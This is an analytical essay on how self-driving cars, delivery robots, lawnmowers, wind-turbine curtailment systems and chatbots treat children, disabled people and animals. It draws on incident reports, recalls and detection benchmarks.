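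The calculation treats the speeds of 17 and 6 mph as exact, though Waymo gave the first as approximate and the second as an upper limit. The result would hold for contact speeds up to 8 mph, and a contact speed below 6 mph would strengthen it. But if the car was actually going 16 mph at the start, then by the same method a car starting at 15 mph would have made contact at about 2 mph instead of stopping first.

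It also assumes that the slower car would have been in the same place when the girl appeared, and that its brakes would have taken hold at the same point on the road. The second assumption slightly understates the benefit of a lower speed, because any system needs a moment between detecting someone and braking, and a slower car covers less ground in that moment. It would have had slightly more room to brake. The girl came from the car's left and the car hit her with its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width and might have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

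None of this shows that Waymo's car broke a rule. It was 8 mph under the limit at the point of impact, either because the software was limiting its speed as a precaution or because the car was still picking up speed after the turn. The arithmetic does show how much depended on 40 feet of road. The reason for driving at 15 mph near a school is that children appear suddenly, and that applied just as much to the queue beyond the end of the zone.

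The world model matters here in a different way from the Uber crash in Tempe. By Waymo's account, detection worked. The difficulty is that for most of the approach there was no girl to detect, so the car could have protected her only by allowing for a child it had no direct evidence of. The total distance a car needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

with $t$ the delay before the brakes take hold. Take a delay of half a second and the same hard braking. The car then needs 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph, 6.6 metres from 15 mph and 3.7 metres from 10 mph. If a child steps out closer than that, even a perfect detector cannot prevent the collision, although it can make the collision gentler.

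Slowing down on one street adds little time. Over 100 metres, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds, and driving at 10 mph adds about nine. But few people would ride in a taxi that crept past every line of stopped cars in Los Angeles. It presumably makes sense to slow down where hidden children are likely, and a school at drop-off time is about the clearest case. The car could have had access to the time and the school's location, and NHTSA reports that other children and a crossing guard were in the area. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and kept to the posted limits. Axios paraphrases Waymo as saying that the car performed exactly as planned. If that is true, the remaining question is whether the plan was cautious enough.

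### A rule for children whom the car cannot see

American traffic law has a rule to protect children hidden by a stopped school bus. When the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. A child crossing in front of the bus may be invisible until she steps out from behind it, but drivers don't need to detect her or predict what she will do. They only have to recognise a large vehicle with flashing lights. This ought to be an ideal rule for self-driving cars, which may be bad at detecting small children.

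Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken laws against passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one of the cars stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed the bus's crossing arm, near students getting off, and then went down the other side past the extended stop arm. Two months later, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation.

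Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all the cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over making way.

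On this account, the cars detected the bus and stopped, or began to, before one rule overrode another. The feature responsible for the override had apparently caused no such trouble until engineers changed the predictor. So the protection for children failed because of a change to another part of the software. To catch this kind of failure, a developer would have to test every new release against stopped school buses, even when the changes have nothing to do with buses.

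The recall report plays down the danger by pointing out that the car's sensors for detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users kept working while it drove past the bus. This reduces the risk somewhat, particularly at 5 mph. But the rule exists so that a child's safety does not depend on a driver seeing her in time, and the car in Santa Monica hit a child even though it detected her as soon as she appeared.

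### After the correction

Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the violations continued after Waymo tested its software on the Austin school district's own buses in December 2025. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, one of them on 12 January.

The January case differed from the pattern in the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car meeting a school bus on a wide street in Austin, with the bus's red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

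In this case the software stopped and asked for help, as most people would want it to when unsure, but a human assistant more than a thousand miles away wrongly answered "No". Asking for help protects a child only if the answer is right. Waymo could require stronger evidence for "go" than for "stay", because a needless wait behind a bus takes a minute or so, while a wrong "No" could kill someone. For example, it could require a second opinion whenever the car's own cameras have detected flashing red lights.

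Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The comparison is fair but limited, because a software fault can be present in thousands of cars at once, not just one driver's. The NTSB also mentions an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, where the children getting on may be slower to cross or less able to get out of the way.

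On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the correction was adequate and why incidents had continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 19 violations documented by the Austin district and six by the Atlanta schools. The Austin figure seems to be an earlier count than Ekbatani's 24. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

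Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished the correction. The problem therefore continued after the update, but it may have become less frequent. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, and nearly a year between the update and the query, of which perhaps 35 weeks fell in term time. If the cars had kept passing buses at the old rate, about four in five of the incidents would have come after the update. A bare majority would mean that the rate had dropped by about three quarters.

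Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company promised to answer the agency's questions and favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The lack of citations is encouraging if it reflects how the cars behave, but some of those months fell in the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the car, report it and write the ticket.

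The most useful number would be the rate of violations per stopped school bus before and after the update. Outsiders cannot calculate it because NHTSA's filing marks the total count of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

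## How well do vehicles and sidewalk robots handle disabled people?

Treviranus's 2017 essay describes Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, and predicts that machines will probably understand him no better than strangers do. In later versions of the story, someone tested software for self-driving cars, and it chose to drive into the wheelchair user. After training on many more wheelchair users, the software made the same choice with more confidence. If that is right, collecting more data, the usual remedy for this kind of bias, can make a car more dangerous to an unusual person.

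### The backwards wheelchair

In *We Count*, a talk from the Covid pandemic, Treviranus gives a first-hand account of testing models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. In 2015, Treviranus tested them on an unusual case, a friend who moves backward in a wheelchair. All the models chose to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. At the retest, the newer models chose to drive on "with greater confidence". Treviranus attributes this to the data, which had made the models more confident that people in wheelchairs move forward.

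There is no particular reason to doubt that some such tests took place, but the talk names no model, developer or dataset, gives no numbers and does not date the retest, so nobody can repeat them. The 2017 essay came out two years after the first tests and does not mention them, although it announces a contest for developers, with secret tests to begin that October. The friend is a man in the essay and a woman in the talk. Perhaps Treviranus disguised a real person, or knows two people who get around this way. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) calls the story anecdotal and gives another version, in which a single model fails to recognise the woman as a person at all. In Treviranus's version, the models apparently recognised a wheelchair user but got her direction wrong, which is a different fault and needs a different repair.

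Treviranus's explanation is more convincing than the evidence for it. Suppose a predictor has watched $n$ wheelchair users and all of them rolled forward. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from an unbroken run, gives

$$P(\text{the next one rolls forward}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The answer is 95.5% after 20 wheelchair users and 99.95% after 2,000. The probability left for someone like Adam falls from about one in 22 to one in 2,002. Neural networks do not apply this formula, but training on examples that all agree also pushes them to leave less probability for exceptions.

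That confidence is justified for nearly every wheelchair user. But when Adam crosses a road, he faces the pavement he has just left, so a predictor that relies on which way his chair points would forecast that he is leaving the road. A second or two of observing his movement ought to correct this, if the software tracks him and gives his movement more weight than his chair's direction. Moura writes that the test used "visual captures" of the friend. If these were still pictures, the models had no movement to go on, and we can learn little from the result about a car that records him approaching the kerb. The story illustrates how a predictor could fail, but it does not establish that any particular car would hit him.

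Treviranus has since generalised the point in a keynote, which W3C's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Accessibility Research Symposium 2023* (2023) reproduces. She argued that disabled people differ from one another more than other people do, so each disabled person would remain an outlier even if developers filled every gap in the data. Tests of detectors support her argument much more strongly for some disabled people than for others.

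### What detectors make of canes and wheelchairs

Until recently, researchers had little outdoor data for testing how well detectors recognise people with mobility aids. The best-known collection of images of such people shows hospitals and other indoor settings, as *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in an outdoor car park in Montréal and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. The scores below are average precision out of 100, averaged over several standards for how closely the detector's box must fit the person.

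| Person | Average of seven detectors | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| In a wheelchair, with someone pushing | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 56.4 | 72.2 |
| Resting with a walker | 45.8 | 53.9 |
| No mobility aid | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| Walking with a walker | 30.0 | 52.2 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 29.4 | 44.2 |
| Using a cane | 9.2 | 14.0 |

The detectors did better on wheelchair users than on people with no aid. Sharma and colleagues found the same in their small set of internet pictures, and both results fit their suggestion that a wheelchair's regular shape helps. The detectors did by far the worst on cane users. A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused people carrying one with people who had no aid.

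Like the earlier scores for children, these scores mix missed people with mislabelled ones. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, counted the two errors separately. They filmed 34 volunteers at a crossroads on a university campus in Graz, Austria. The largest of their standard detectors gave these results:

| Person | Correct label | Wrong label | Missed |
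|---|---|---|---|
| No mobility aid | 89.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Wheelchair | 96.8% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Wheeled walker | 92.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Crutches | 70.1% | 29.0% | 0.9% |
| Cane | 64.3% | 34.1% | 1.7% |

The detector mislabelled about a third of the cane users but failed to detect fewer than one in fifty. It missed people without a mobility aid more often than any group with one. The problem with canes and crutches in Graz was therefore classification, which would cause harm later, when a planner allows a person with crutches the same time to cross as anyone else.

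These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easier than those a car faces. People with mobility aids made up 52% of the labelled people in the Graz training images, whereas *nuScenes* has about 414 adult labels for every wheelchair label. The detectors were also trained and tested at the same crossroads, using a camera high above the street. The Montréal camera was on a four-metre pole. A car's camera is lower, so a parked car can easily block its view of someone seated.

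Nobody in either set of recordings needed a mobility aid. The Montréal volunteers were graduate students who swapped equipment during each session, and the Graz volunteers were able-bodied too. Acting probably matters less for detection than for prediction, since a wheelchair looks much the same whoever sits in it. A healthy student can imitate a limp but is unlikely to reproduce the pauses of a person in pain or the wandering path of someone like Adam, so a predictor trained on these recordings would learn how the volunteers think disabled people move.

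The Montréal results also show that a small change of scene can disrupt a detector. Most of the test images came from a session not used in training, though it was filmed in the same car park on the same day. In that session, every method scored below 10 out of 100 for tracking cane users. The best score was above 60 in another session, parts of which were used in training. The low-scoring session contained only three cane users, so the size of the drop may be partly due to chance.

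Tracking was unreliable for other people too. The left-out session contained 35 labelled tracks, but the best combination of detector and tracker produced 451. Some of the extra tracks were presumably false alarms, and others were the same people under new identities. Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's history in a similar way in Tempe. A system needs that history most for people whose label is a poor guide to how they will move.

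### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

The best-documented collision between a sidewalk robot and a disabled person was not caused by a failure of detection. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept swerving into his path. He was filming it on his phone, and when he accelerated to get around it, the robot braked in front of him and he ran into it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*.

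Serve said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead caused the robot to get in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state". So the robot had detected Chaney, but two features meant for safety failed him.

Serve did not explain why the prediction went wrong. The robot and the scooter may have kept moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. People usually resolve this with a glance or a sideways step, but a scooter cannot move sideways and has to swing out before it can turn. A prediction model trained on pedestrians could mistake that swing for a change of direction, and the robot could then enter the rider's path as it moved to avoid the scooter. Some viewers accused Chaney of hitting the robot on purpose, which he denied. Serve's statement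 supports his claim that the robot blocked him, but does not establish whether he could have stopped in time.

A rough calculation suggests that he may not have had much chance. Take a scooter moving at 2 metres per second, a rider who needs one second to react, and brakes that slow the scooter by 2 metres per second squared. With the stopping formula that applied to the car in Santa Monica, the scooter needs

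$$2 \times 1 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 3 \text{ metres}$$

These figures are assumed, not measured in West Hollywood. A robot designed to stop when someone is close will stop when that person has the least room left. If it stops across the scooter's path when the scooter is only two metres away, this fail-safe stop makes a collision very likely.

In Pittsburgh in 2019, a delivery robot endangered a wheelchair user by standing still on a curb cut, the small ramp from the road up to the sidewalk. She was crossing the road and could not get past the robot, which left her stuck in the road. A person on foot would have stepped onto the curb beside it, perhaps without noticing the problem. The company briefly withdrew its robots after she described the incident online.

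A full stop is safe only if nobody needs the space the machine occupies. Engineers like it because a stationary machine cannot run into anybody, but the machine can still do harm by being in the way. A curb cut is about the worst place on a street to stop because it is narrow and some people have to use it. Emergency vehicles can need the space as well. Within days of the West Hollywood collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire truck that had its emergency signals on.

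This error is easy to build into a robot whose planner penalizes only collisions. Blocking someone carries no penalty, so the robot always stops when it is unsure. The company's records will also show no problem, because stranding a woman in the road doesn't count as a collision. A planner that penalizes blocking has to predict who might want to get past, and a better world model helps only if the planner uses that prediction to decide what the robot does.

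Drivers at level crossings are supposed to wait until there is room to leave before they enter. A robot could follow the same rule at curb cuts, waiting on the pavement to one side of the ramp until the far side is clear. It would need a map of the ramps and would lose a few seconds. This would prevent most of the blockages caused by the robot's planner, but a robot whose motor has failed will stay where it is until someone moves it. Pennsylvania allows delivery robots that weigh up to 500 pounds empty, and few wheelchair users could push one that heavy aside.

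The West Hollywood case is harder because a robot programmed to keep moving near a person when it can't interpret the scene would sometimes cause the collision that stopping is meant to prevent. It would probably have been best for the robot to stop earlier, while Chaney still had three or four metres to choose a way round and could rely on it to stay put. An early stop causes little inconvenience on a wide pavement, but on a narrow one it may just block him sooner.

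Nobody knows how often such incidents happen. Two in six years are too few to estimate a rate, and both became public only because the people involved had an audience. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and abuse about his disability. People accused the woman in Pittsburgh of whining, since the robot had not hit her. Such reactions may discourage others from complaining, so a shortage of complaints is poor evidence that disabled people get past robots without trouble.

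Researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, who felt they would have to compete with robots for space on the pavement. The participants were looking at a video and pictures of robots, so their answers reflect what they expect more than what has happened to them. The same researchers interviewed eight people who design or study robots, who said that companies often turn to accessibility only after something has gone wrong. Serve promised improvements after Chaney's video spread. He had asked the company for a more lasting change, a council of disabled people to advise it.

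### People who find a robot by touch or sound

Many sidewalk robots rely on pedestrians to help avoid collisions. The robot slows or stops, and the pedestrian sees it and walks around it, as the robot predicted. A blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there and may keep walking straight until her cane hits it.

When a robot stops to give way, it becomes easier for a sighted pedestrian to deal with but harder for a blind pedestrian to locate, because whatever sound its wheels were making stops too. If the pedestrian's cane then taps the robot, the robot detects an object within a few centimetres, which is a reason to stay stopped. The pedestrian cannot tell whether the cane has hit a bin that will stay where it is or a machine about to roll off, or on which side it is safe to pass. Blind and partially sighted people described similar problems with several kinds of mobile robot to the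 researchers Bhat and Zhao. They said the robots were dangerous, and that they were unfamiliar moving obstacles whose intentions they could not read.

A guide dog steers around obstacles and the person follows, so the two move as one wide body, and the dog's movement is a better clue than the person's to where they will go. A tracker that treats them as a pedestrian and a separate animal may predict that the person will carry straight on after the dog has begun to turn. Observers in one American city also saw dogs bark and lunge at delivery robots. Guide dogs are better trained than that, but a loose or excited pet next to a robot seriously distracts a working dog.

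Adding a beep to a robot would help a blind person notice and locate it, but would also add noise for someone listening for traffic. A spoken message such as "stopped, pass on my left" would give more information, if the robot then stayed still.

Robots can also warn blind people about other hazards. Coco Robotics, which operates about 1,000 delivery robots, agreed in April 2026 to report hazards its robots encounter to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). The app speaks a warning about 10 metres before the hazard, which gives someone walking at 1.3 metres per second nearly eight seconds of notice. BlindSquare's developer, Ilkka Pirttimaa, said that badly parked electric scooters make some blind people afraid to use pavements at all.

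The warnings can be out of date because they depend on the last report. Coco might keep a toppled scooter on its map for six hours. If someone picks it up after one hour, users could hear false warnings for the next five, unless another robot passes or a user reports that the way is clear. The map will also miss some hazards in places no robot has visited that day. Still, a false warning does much less harm than tripping over a scooter, and no city keeps a map this current.

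Coco's maps have apparently helped wheelchair users too. In the Abbot Kinney area of Los Angeles, where some kerbs are 14 inches high, the company found that new curb cuts at just three places would connect the whole neighbourhood. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, said that the city had installed them. This account comes from the company, but anyone can go and check the ramps. The maps also show that a robot company can know where the curb cuts are, which is the information a robot would need to avoid stopping on one.

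### What disabled riders stand to gain

Automated cars offer disabled people much more than delivery robots do. A blind person could travel at any hour without relying on a relative or on a driver who might refuse her guide dog. In 2020/21, 22% of people in the UK, or 14.6 million, reported a disability, according to King's College London's *Social inclusion and autonomous vehicles*. Many of them drive or have no trouble with buses, so fewer would gain, but the number must still be in the millions.

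These gains must be weighed against the risks above, even for the same person. A wheelchair user who has reason to fear a robot on a curb cut may badly want a driverless taxi. Holding back every automated vehicle because of poor pedestrian detection would be a mistake, since the human drivers who would stay on the road also hit disabled people. But most of the gain depends on things that driverless cars do not yet do.

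The University of Alberta's *Race to market self-driving cars leaving people with disabilities behind* (2019) describes how a taxi driver helps a visually impaired passenger by dropping them off somewhere familiar and helping with luggage or a service dog, and may even guide them to their bus or train. The article predicted that driverless cars were five to ten years away. Some have since arrived, but they still can't give this kind of physical help. More recently, Indigo Ayling of RiDC, a British research organisation that works with disabled consumers, told Autonomous Vehicle International that difficulties with boarding, information and the absence of staff will persist or get worse unless designers deal with them.

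Some of the help is missing because the car's model doesn't represent what the passenger needs. If a taxi stops 30 metres past the door, a sighted passenger can walk back, but a blind passenger needs to know which way the door is and that the car has not let her out beside a trench. A planner that models a drop-off as a legal place to stop near the address would rate both trips as equally successful.

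The obstacles for wheelchair users are more physical. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, summarise a review of 57 studies that recommends ramps no steeper than 1:8 and room for powered chairs up to 1.51 metres long. A vehicle floor 30 centimetres above the pavement would therefore need a ramp at least 2.4 metres long, and the rider needs at least another 1.5 metres of clear ground to line up with it. So a robotaxi has to stop where there are nearly four metres free beside it, preferably without blocking a curb cut.

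Once inside, the chair has to be fastened down. The review recommends that riders be able to do this without help, but no standard yet provides for this with all wheelchairs. It is also better to plan for wheelchairs from the start. Ahmed and colleagues cite a simulation of shuttles in which adding wheelchair access to an existing design cut the driving range by 38%, while a vehicle designed for access avoided this loss. Severs (2025), in *Advancing Autonomy for All*, also argues for considering the whole population early in the design of shared automated vehicles.

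A car that could identify which kind of wheelchair was approaching could prepare the right boarding procedure. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether image classifiers can tell manual chairs from powered ones, which are generally heavier and larger. They trained four classifiers on 4,362 outside images and tested them on 194 photographs. The best classified 92.1% of the photographs correctly, recognising 94.8% of the manual chairs but only 83.7% of the powered ones. Mistaking a powered chair for a manual one is probably the worse error, since the car might then prepare for too light and too small a load. Another classifier scored 75.6%, slightly below the 75.8% it would have scored by labelling every chair manual, since 147 of the 194 photographs showed manual chairs.

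The test covers boarding, so it provides little evidence about whether a car would avoid hitting a wheelchair user. When the best classifier classified only the 70% of images it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 98%. A car could sensibly send the remaining images to a person, or ask the rider, who knows what kind of chair it is. Strong blur cut the classifier's balanced score for the two types of chair from 0.89 to as low as 0.60, so a car with a dirty lens would need to ask more often. The researchers left out 116 candidate images because they showed children. This was a reasonable way to protect the children's privacy, but it means the benchmark cannot show how well any of the classifiers would handle a child's wheelchair.

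## How do autonomous machines and AI agents treat animals?

Most of the evidence about how machines treat animals comes from experiments, carcass counts and the occasional security camera, because animals cannot film a robot or ask its maker for changes, as Mark Chaney could when one blocked his scooter. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a machine failed to detect an animal or detected it and gave it no value.

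### Hedgehogs and robot lawnmowers

Some owners let robot lawnmowers run after dark, when hedgehogs are active. European hedgehogs are declining in several countries. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) describes tests carried out in 2020 of 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rehabilitation centres. The researchers usually placed the carcass three metres in front of the mower, so that the blades were running at full speed when the mower reached it. They tested each model on hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

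No mower, including the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, detected a hedgehog without touching it. In the 54 tests on young hedgehogs weighing under 200 grams, no mower detected the animal at all. With larger hedgehogs, many mowers nudged the body or flipped it over, then turned away without visibly damaging it. Others drove over it. Sometimes a safety sensor stopped the blades in time. When it didn't, the injuries ranged from small puncture wounds to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation. Even a small wound can kill a live hedgehog if it becomes infected.

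Some of the youngest hedgehogs were unmarked because they fit under the blades. But the researchers had set every mower to its highest cut to protect the test lawn, so mowers set to cut grass shorter might do more damage.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023) reports the team's 2023 tests of 19 models, including some from the first round. One mower turned away before touching the carcass, but drove over it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the mower had sensed something larger in the background, such as their camera. Hedgehogs about 7 centimetres tall were most likely to be injured, presumably because they are low enough to slip under the front of the mower and tall enough to reach the blades.

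The newer models generally did less harm, so a mower can become safer without getting better at detecting hedgehogs. In the first tests, mowers with a skid plate or blades that fold away on impact did less damage. In the second round, no feature showed a clear effect, but only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, and each model was tested only about ten times.

Rasmussen and colleagues then proposed a standard safety test using dummies that they were developing for manufacturers to 3D-print. Each mower would be tested 60 times with a small dummy and 60 times with a large one, in three positions. A mower could carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it never drove over a dummy, and it would fail outright if its blades damaged one. This is a demanding standard, but a mower that drives over one dummy in a hundred would still have about a 30% chance of passing all 120 trials. The small dummy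 represents a young hedgehog that has left its mother, so the test leaves out the smallest animals, which no mower detected in 2020.

The collision tests with robot mowers used dead hedgehogs, which can't run away. *Facing Danger* describes experiments on how live hedgehogs react to the mowers. Some ran away, while others stayed put, most often with their snouts tucked inwards, a posture the researchers could not reproduce with a carcass. The collision tests therefore measure what happens to a hedgehog that stays put, and they can't show how many hedgehogs the mowers kill in gardens.

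None of the mowers in the 2023 tests had a camera. Newer models that steer by camera may do better, particularly if they can see in the dark. The proposed test would be a good way to find out. Until then, the researchers advise owners to run mowers only in daylight and to check the lawn first. Cologne banned robot mowers from running at night in 2024. Like the rule about stopped school buses, the ban protects animals that the machine cannot detect. It is a small inconvenience for owners, who can still mow during the day.

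### Pets, kangaroos and driving data

In October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop. About a month later another Waymo struck a small unleashed dog in the city. Both animals died. Waymo said the cat had darted under its car as the car was pulling away.

A car's sensors point outwards, so they have difficulty detecting a cat underneath it. The software can allow for the cat only if it keeps a record that the cat went under and has not come out. If it deletes objects from its world model when they leave view, the car would drive off. It is unclear from Waymo's explanation whether its software had detected the cat, or would have waited if it had. Present rules put people before animals, as a later section explains, so a car should not swerve into a cyclist to save a cat, but waiting a few seconds before pulling away seldom endangers anyone.

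Two deaths are not enough to show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, who also run over pets. Driving datasets do not help much either, since they contain few animals and the *nuScenes* contest leaves animals out. *nuScenes* also puts every species under a single label, so even a detector that learned the label perfectly would not give the predictor an animal's species, although cats and deer move very differently.

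Software can also detect an animal and put it in the wrong place. In 2017, Volvo said that its animal detection system had trouble judging the distance of kangaroos, because a kangaroo in mid-hop looks further away than it is. A simple camera system can make this mistake if it assumes that an animal's feet are on the ground. On a flat road, its estimate of the distance is

$$D_{\text{est}} = D \times \frac{h_c}{h_c - h_f}$$

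where $D$ is the true distance, $h_c$ is the height of the camera and $h_f$ is the height of the animal's feet above the road. Take a camera 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 30 metres away with its feet half a metre off the ground. The system places it almost 47 metres away. When the kangaroo lands, it seems to jump 17 metres towards the car. More pictures of kangaroos would not correct the formula. A sensor that measures distance directly would avoid the problem, as would software that knows that kangaroos leave the ground.

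### Stopping a turbine for an eagle

IdentiFlight is a camera system that detects eagles near wind turbines and stops the turbines before the birds reach the blades. Energy companies have a legal reason to buy it because they can be prosecuted if their turbines kill protected species.

*Eagles enter rotor-swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* covers the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, which has 47 camera units. Each unit has eight fixed wide-angle cameras that detect moving objects. A movable pair of high-resolution cameras then estimates an object's distance and photographs it ten times a second. According to the paper, the software sorts objects within 1,000 metres into "eagle" and "noneagle" and records each bird's position about once a second.

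McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, describe how the system determines when to stop a turbine. It uses two imaginary cylinders around the turbine, which for most of the study had radii of 150 and 350 metres. The turbine always stops if an object enters the inner cylinder and the software classifies it as an eagle with at least 90% confidence. For an eagle between the two cylinders, the software uses the bird's speed and direction to estimate how soon it could hit the turbine, and stops the turbine if that time is below a threshold, at first 10 seconds and later 15. The system does not stop the turbine for eagles outside the outer cylinder.

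The first evaluation, *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared Top of the World with a wind farm 15 kilometres away that did not have the system. Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at the other site. The researchers combined these figures into a reduction of 82%, roughly as follows:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.63}{1 + 1.13} \approx 0.83$$

The calculation assumes that without IdentiFlight, deaths at Top of the World would also have risen by 113%. That could be right if more eagles were visiting the whole area, which The Wildlife Society mentions as a possible reason for the rise. If the rise happened only at the other site, the better estimate is 63%.

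Huso and Dalthorp objected to this assumption in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*. They also objected that the study had only one site with the system and one year of data after installation, and that it left out seven of 42 reported deaths. They estimated a 50% reduction, with an interval running from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase, so they thought the data could not show whether the system worked.

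McClure and colleagues replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023). They said searchers had found the seven missing eagles by chance or outside the search areas, so the study's own rules excluded them. They also criticised the reanalysis for ignoring the comparison site. Both points seem fair, but the sample is still small.

By then McClure and colleagues had published their 2022 follow-up, which compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site, left out the installation period and added data from 2020. They estimated an 85% reduction in eagle deaths, with an interval from 12% to 100%. In the four years before installation, searchers found 18 dead eagles at Top of the World and seven at the comparison site. In the roughly 16 months afterwards, they found two and four, respectively.

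As a rough check, if the old rate had continued at Top of the World, searchers should have found about six dead eagles there in the later period. If deaths occur independently, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 5%. So the system probably saves eagles, but six carcasses across two sites are too few to show whether it prevents half the deaths or nearly all of them. Some support comes from 13 wind farms in southern Spain, where human observers halved griffon vulture deaths by having turbines stopped.

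AI systems that stop wind turbines to protect eagles order many unnecessary stops. Chris McClure told Wyoming Public Media that one such system shuts turbines down far more often than a person would, because it detects many more eagles. Every stop loses power and adds wear, according to *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*. For that study, researchers ran such a system for a year in California without slowing any turbines, and recorded the stops it would have ordered so that they could count those caused by misidentified birds.

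Even if a classifier identified every eagle correctly, most of the cost of stopping turbines would remain, because most eagles that come close to a turbine miss it. Suppose eagles trigger 5,000 stops a year at a wind farm where ten would otherwise die. At least 4,990 of those stops would be unnecessary, but nobody could know in advance which ones. A wind farm can accept far more false alarms than Uber could in Tempe, because stopping a turbine endangers nobody and mostly just loses electricity.

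IdentiFlight's protection is also narrow. When a system is set up to stop turbines only for eagles, it classifies a hawk as a "noneagle" and the turbine keeps turning, even if the cameras capture the hawk clearly. Better cameras would not change this, because the limit comes from the choice of which birds to protect.

### What chatbots say about animals

Language models can harm animals through the advice they give. AnimalHarmBench, a test presented in 2025, attempts to measure this risk, according to its developers at Sentient Futures. Another language model grades the tested model's answers. A later test with different questions and scoring used the same name until May 2026 and is now called ANIMA.

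*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduced ANIMA, a benchmark of 26 questions that has since grown to 115. One question asks for help with a business proposal for a protein bar made from crickets. The judge passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer mentions harm to animals when the user hasn't, or offers a less harmful option that costs little more. Answers that refuse to discuss the subject score poorly.

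Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* gives results for four small models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.78, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.68, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 0.64. All four scored above 0.9 on avoiding prejudice against particular species. They did worst at citing scientific evidence about what animals can feel, where none scored above 0.34. That criterion probably measures style more than concern, since a chatbot can give a farmer kind and sensible advice without citing a study.

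The scale's usable range is also narrower than it looks. On an earlier version, a Qwen model instructed to oppose all discrimination between species scored only about 0.84. When told to play a strict follower of Descartes, who thought of animals as machines, it still scored about 0.56. With no instruction it scored 0.79, although it often treated the use of animals as normal without comment.

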